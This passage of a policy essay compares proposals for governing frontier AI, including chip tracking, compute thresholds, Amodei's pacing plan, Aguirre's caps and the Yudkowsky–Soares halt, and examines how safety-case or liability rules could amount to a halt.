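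## International agreement, and whether to slow or stop

McKee wants countries to agree on how to regulate the chips that AI developers need. In a 2023 written interview, he said governments should know in detail who has enough chips to build frontier models, and what type of chips they have. He also called it unjust for a few Western governments or corporations to decide the rules and risks of AI for the rest of the world.

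These two wishes are hard to satisfy together. American firms design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few governments could therefore start tracking chips without wider agreement. An agreement that gave Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia a real say would take longer to negotiate, but it might last longer, because a country that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to turn away a company that wants to build an untracked data centre there. McKee does not say how much delay he would accept for wider participation.

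McKee has pointed to precedents, telling Clearer Thinking that many countries had agreed to ban landmines, and that the world had largely repaired the ozone layer and partly contained the spread of nuclear weapons.

The 1997 landmine treaty is the least encouraging of these. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five countries that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

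The ozone agreement worked much better, and every country eventually ratified it. Only a few companies made the harmful chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few makers, but nobody has a safe substitute for it.

The closest parallel to chip tracking is the work of nuclear inspectors, who account for the uranium and plutonium a country would need for a bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their arsenals while the other members promised not to build any, which is the sort of inequality McKee objects to.

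McKee hopes for a similarly mixed success with AI. He argues that even a 10 percent chance would justify the attempt, but a campaigner could make the same argument for a treaty to stop AI development, so it is not a reason to prefer his plan to a halt.

Governments have made only a small start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports.

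### Tracking chips

Under a tracking system, the manufacturer would record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report resales and declare any large cluster. Inspectors could visit to check where chips are, or a trusted server could check remotely by sending a chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location check on exported chips. Amodei supports it and two other chip bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

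Knowing where chips are does not show how they are being used. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research to make models more capable, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. A government could then cap the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

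Most existing rules are based instead on the size of a single training run. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would therefore take about 32,000 of these chips 90 days. A cluster that large is expensive and hard to hide.

The difficulty is that developers now need less computing power for the same result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

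*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. It would then need about 150 chips instead of 32,000, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room. To keep covering the same models, a regulator would have to lower its threshold by 83 percent every year, and would soon be inspecting universities and medium-sized businesses.

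Anthropic now thinks the usual training-compute threshold is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to the Chinese news story *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

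In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another user replied that Anthropic had referred only to "most" of its models, so the largest may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

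Chip tracking is still worth having, but a limit on single training runs is a weak way to use it. Researchers need a lot of computing power to discover better algorithms, and Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on a company's total spending on making models more capable, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would cover those experiments too. It would be less effective against a small group that copies the results afterwards.

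Another option is to measure the model directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, and McKee wants developers to make such forecasts. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

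### Three other plans

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI progress. According to McKee's review of their book, they would ban owning more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI, outside a monitoring system, and would end the publication of AI research. Eight H100s would need about a thousand years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit therefore leaves a very wide margin, which looks less strange if algorithms keep improving.

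The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes a position between theirs and McKee's in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would let companies build powerful AI tools, but not systems that combine high intelligence, wide generality and the ability to act on their own. Governments would cap training at 10^27 operations and limit how fast a system could run. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability.

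Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), adding that it would "still seem fast". His November plan would require a company to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model. If a new model was much more capable than its predecessors, the company could not use it to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days.

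| Plan | Goal | Threshold | Enforcer | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKee | Continued development under strong safety rules | None given in his interviews | Governments, with an international agreement on chips | Passing safety checks before training and before release |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A halt to AI progress | More than eight GPUs outside monitoring | Treaty members, who could bomb data centres as a last resort | Knowing how to build superintelligence safely |
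| Aguirre | Powerful tools, but no autonomous AI that outperforms people across the board | 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 per second for running | National regulators, backed by a treaty | International agreement to raise the cap |
| Amodei | Slower progress at the frontier | A significant increase in capability | A US government agency | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend |

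Kaplan's disclosure undermines Aguirre's numbers above all, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the computing power that Aguirre's training cap allows. Aguirre's liability rule would still apply to these models if they had all three properties, because the rule depends on what a system can do.

McKee and Amodei are much closer to each other than either is to Yudkowsky and Soares. Both want outside testing and a check before training starts, and Amodei would also let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk. McKee's main addition is the waiting period, which is easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe because an auditor only has to check a date and how the company has used the model.

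A wait of 60 to 90 days would not gain much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported two steps that Anthropic is taking on its own: a trial wait of 14 days, and a delay of at least six weeks before it starts training its next model. Lifland's group expects the 14-day wait to gain about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up, but the longer delay to gain only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates come from a speculative model, but it is plausible that stopping one activity achieves little while the others go on.

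Lifland's more important objection concerns China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, puts the American lead over China at several months. If both are right, the United States cannot slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without falling behind.

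McKee faces the same problem. Strict national rules are much easier to keep if other countries have them too, so how strict the rest of his programme can be may depend on the international agreement, which he describes only in outline.

### The dispute over a halt

In his 2025 review, McKee called the proposals for a halt "outlandish on their face". He thought the eight-GPU limit seemed laughable, but said he had been ready to take it seriously if the book showed how it could work. He wanted to know how governments, corporations and billionaires would react, and whether the limit would be legal. He made the same complaint about ending the publication of research. He added that some of these measures might wreck the economy, and that voters would then vote out any politician who proposed them.

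His alternative was a larger coalition behind five to ten proposals that were more acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for concentrating on AI progress alone, since other issues might distract from it. McKee thought they needed a stronger case for giving up potential allies.

One commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, replied that the book's online material contained more detailed plans, but agreed that the final part would have been better with more input from the institute's governance specialists. McKee answered that most people, especially audiobook listeners, would never look online. He has a point about persuading the public, but putting a policy's details online does not make the policy unworkable.

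Another reader thought a halt followed from the book's main claim. This reader argued that if building superintelligence would kill everyone, countries need an agreement to prevent it, and that authors who don't know how to negotiate one can reasonably leave that to people who do. Even this reader would have set the limit higher than eight GPUs. So McKee cannot reject a halt just because it would be difficult. He also has to think that the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, or that his own measures would reduce it enough.

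MIRI supplied much of the missing detail two months after the book appeared. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer. MIRI concedes in the draft that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

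The treaty is a better answer to McKee's question about how a halt would work than to his question about how to get governments to accept it. Kaplan's disclosure also strengthens the case for ending the publication of AI research, one of the measures McKee thought the book had left unexplained. If better algorithms keep reducing how many chips developers need, a limit on chips alone will gradually stop working, so a lasting halt has to restrict research as well. Restricting research makes a halt more coherent but even harder to get governments to accept, since they would have to police what scientists study and publish.

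McKee may well be right that his own approach is more likely to succeed, but comparing it with a halt depends on how much risk each would remove as well as how likely each is to be adopted. Suppose his rules have a 30 percent chance of adoption and would remove a tenth of the risk, while a halt has a 3 percent chance and would remove nine-tenths. On average, his rules would remove 3 percent of the risk and the halt 2.7 percent. If the halt's chance of adoption rose to 6 percent, it would remove 5.4 percent on average. Nobody knows the real figures. The two campaigns may also affect each other, since a demand for a halt could make strict rules look moderate or discredit the whole subject.

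McKee's own international proposals would not pass the test he set for Yudkowsky and Soares. In his interviews he does not say how many chips someone would have to own to be tracked, who would keep the register, or what would happen to a country that refused to join. He also does not say what governments should do with the information, and a register would not restrict anyone without rules attached to it.

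McKee can fairly answer that a modest proposal needs less explanation than a drastic one. Keeping a list of large data centres would not threaten the economy, and governments could correct mistakes along the way. But this defence works only while his proposals stay modest, and he has said that strong enough requirements might restrict development. AIGS Canada, which he advises, published a plan for Canada in October 2025. An adviser need not agree with everything an organisation publishes, so that plan cannot be used to supply details missing from his own proposals.

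Supporters of pacing have a similar problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, complained of pacing that "no one knows what that means" or how to carry it out. He warned that unless this was worked out, policymakers would turn to a flawed version.

### When a safety rule becomes a halt

A government could stop frontier AI development without explicitly banning it. The most direct way would be to require proof of safety before training, which developers may be unable to provide. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

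Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a regulator wanted 95 percent confidence that a model would do something seriously harmful in fewer than one task in a million, the developer would have to run about 3 million test tasks without a failure. A model that just met this standard and carried out a billion tasks a day could still cause serious harm a thousand times a day. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. Before training there is no model to test, so the evidence would be even weaker. If the law resolved every doubt against the developer, nobody could train a more capable model.

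Strict liability could have the same effect if the law also required developers to insure themselves. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 a year, a fair annual premium is $100 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If the chance is 1 in 100, the premium is $10 billion, which would drive out all but the richest. No insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, so requiring full cover would stop every developer, however small the risk. Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, so his version of liability would let a careful developer carry on.

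A power to recall dangerous models would usually be milder, since the company could fix the fault and release the model again. But if every frontier model had the same fault and nobody knew how to fix it, the reason for recalling one would apply to them all. A recall also comes too late once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

Approval rules have led to a halt before. The European Union had a working procedure for authorising genetically modified crops, but approved none between 1998 and 2004 because several member governments blocked them. In contrast, the United States encouraged nuclear power. When private insurers could not cover the cost of a major accident, Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 so that companies would still build reactors.

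AI today looks more like nuclear power in 1957 than like genetically modified maize. Few Europeans felt they were missing anything without the maize, but governments want AI, rich companies are building it, and many people already depend on it. Westover likewise expects strong pressure to keep going, which would lead auditors to approve dangerous models and let companies continue as before with "a stamp of approval". He also mentions the opposite risk, that the rules might stop development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

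McKee expects that strong requirements might slow development by themselves. That looks optimistic unless the law sets out in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If training must wait in such cases, he would have to defend his rules against the objections he made to Yudkowsky and Soares.
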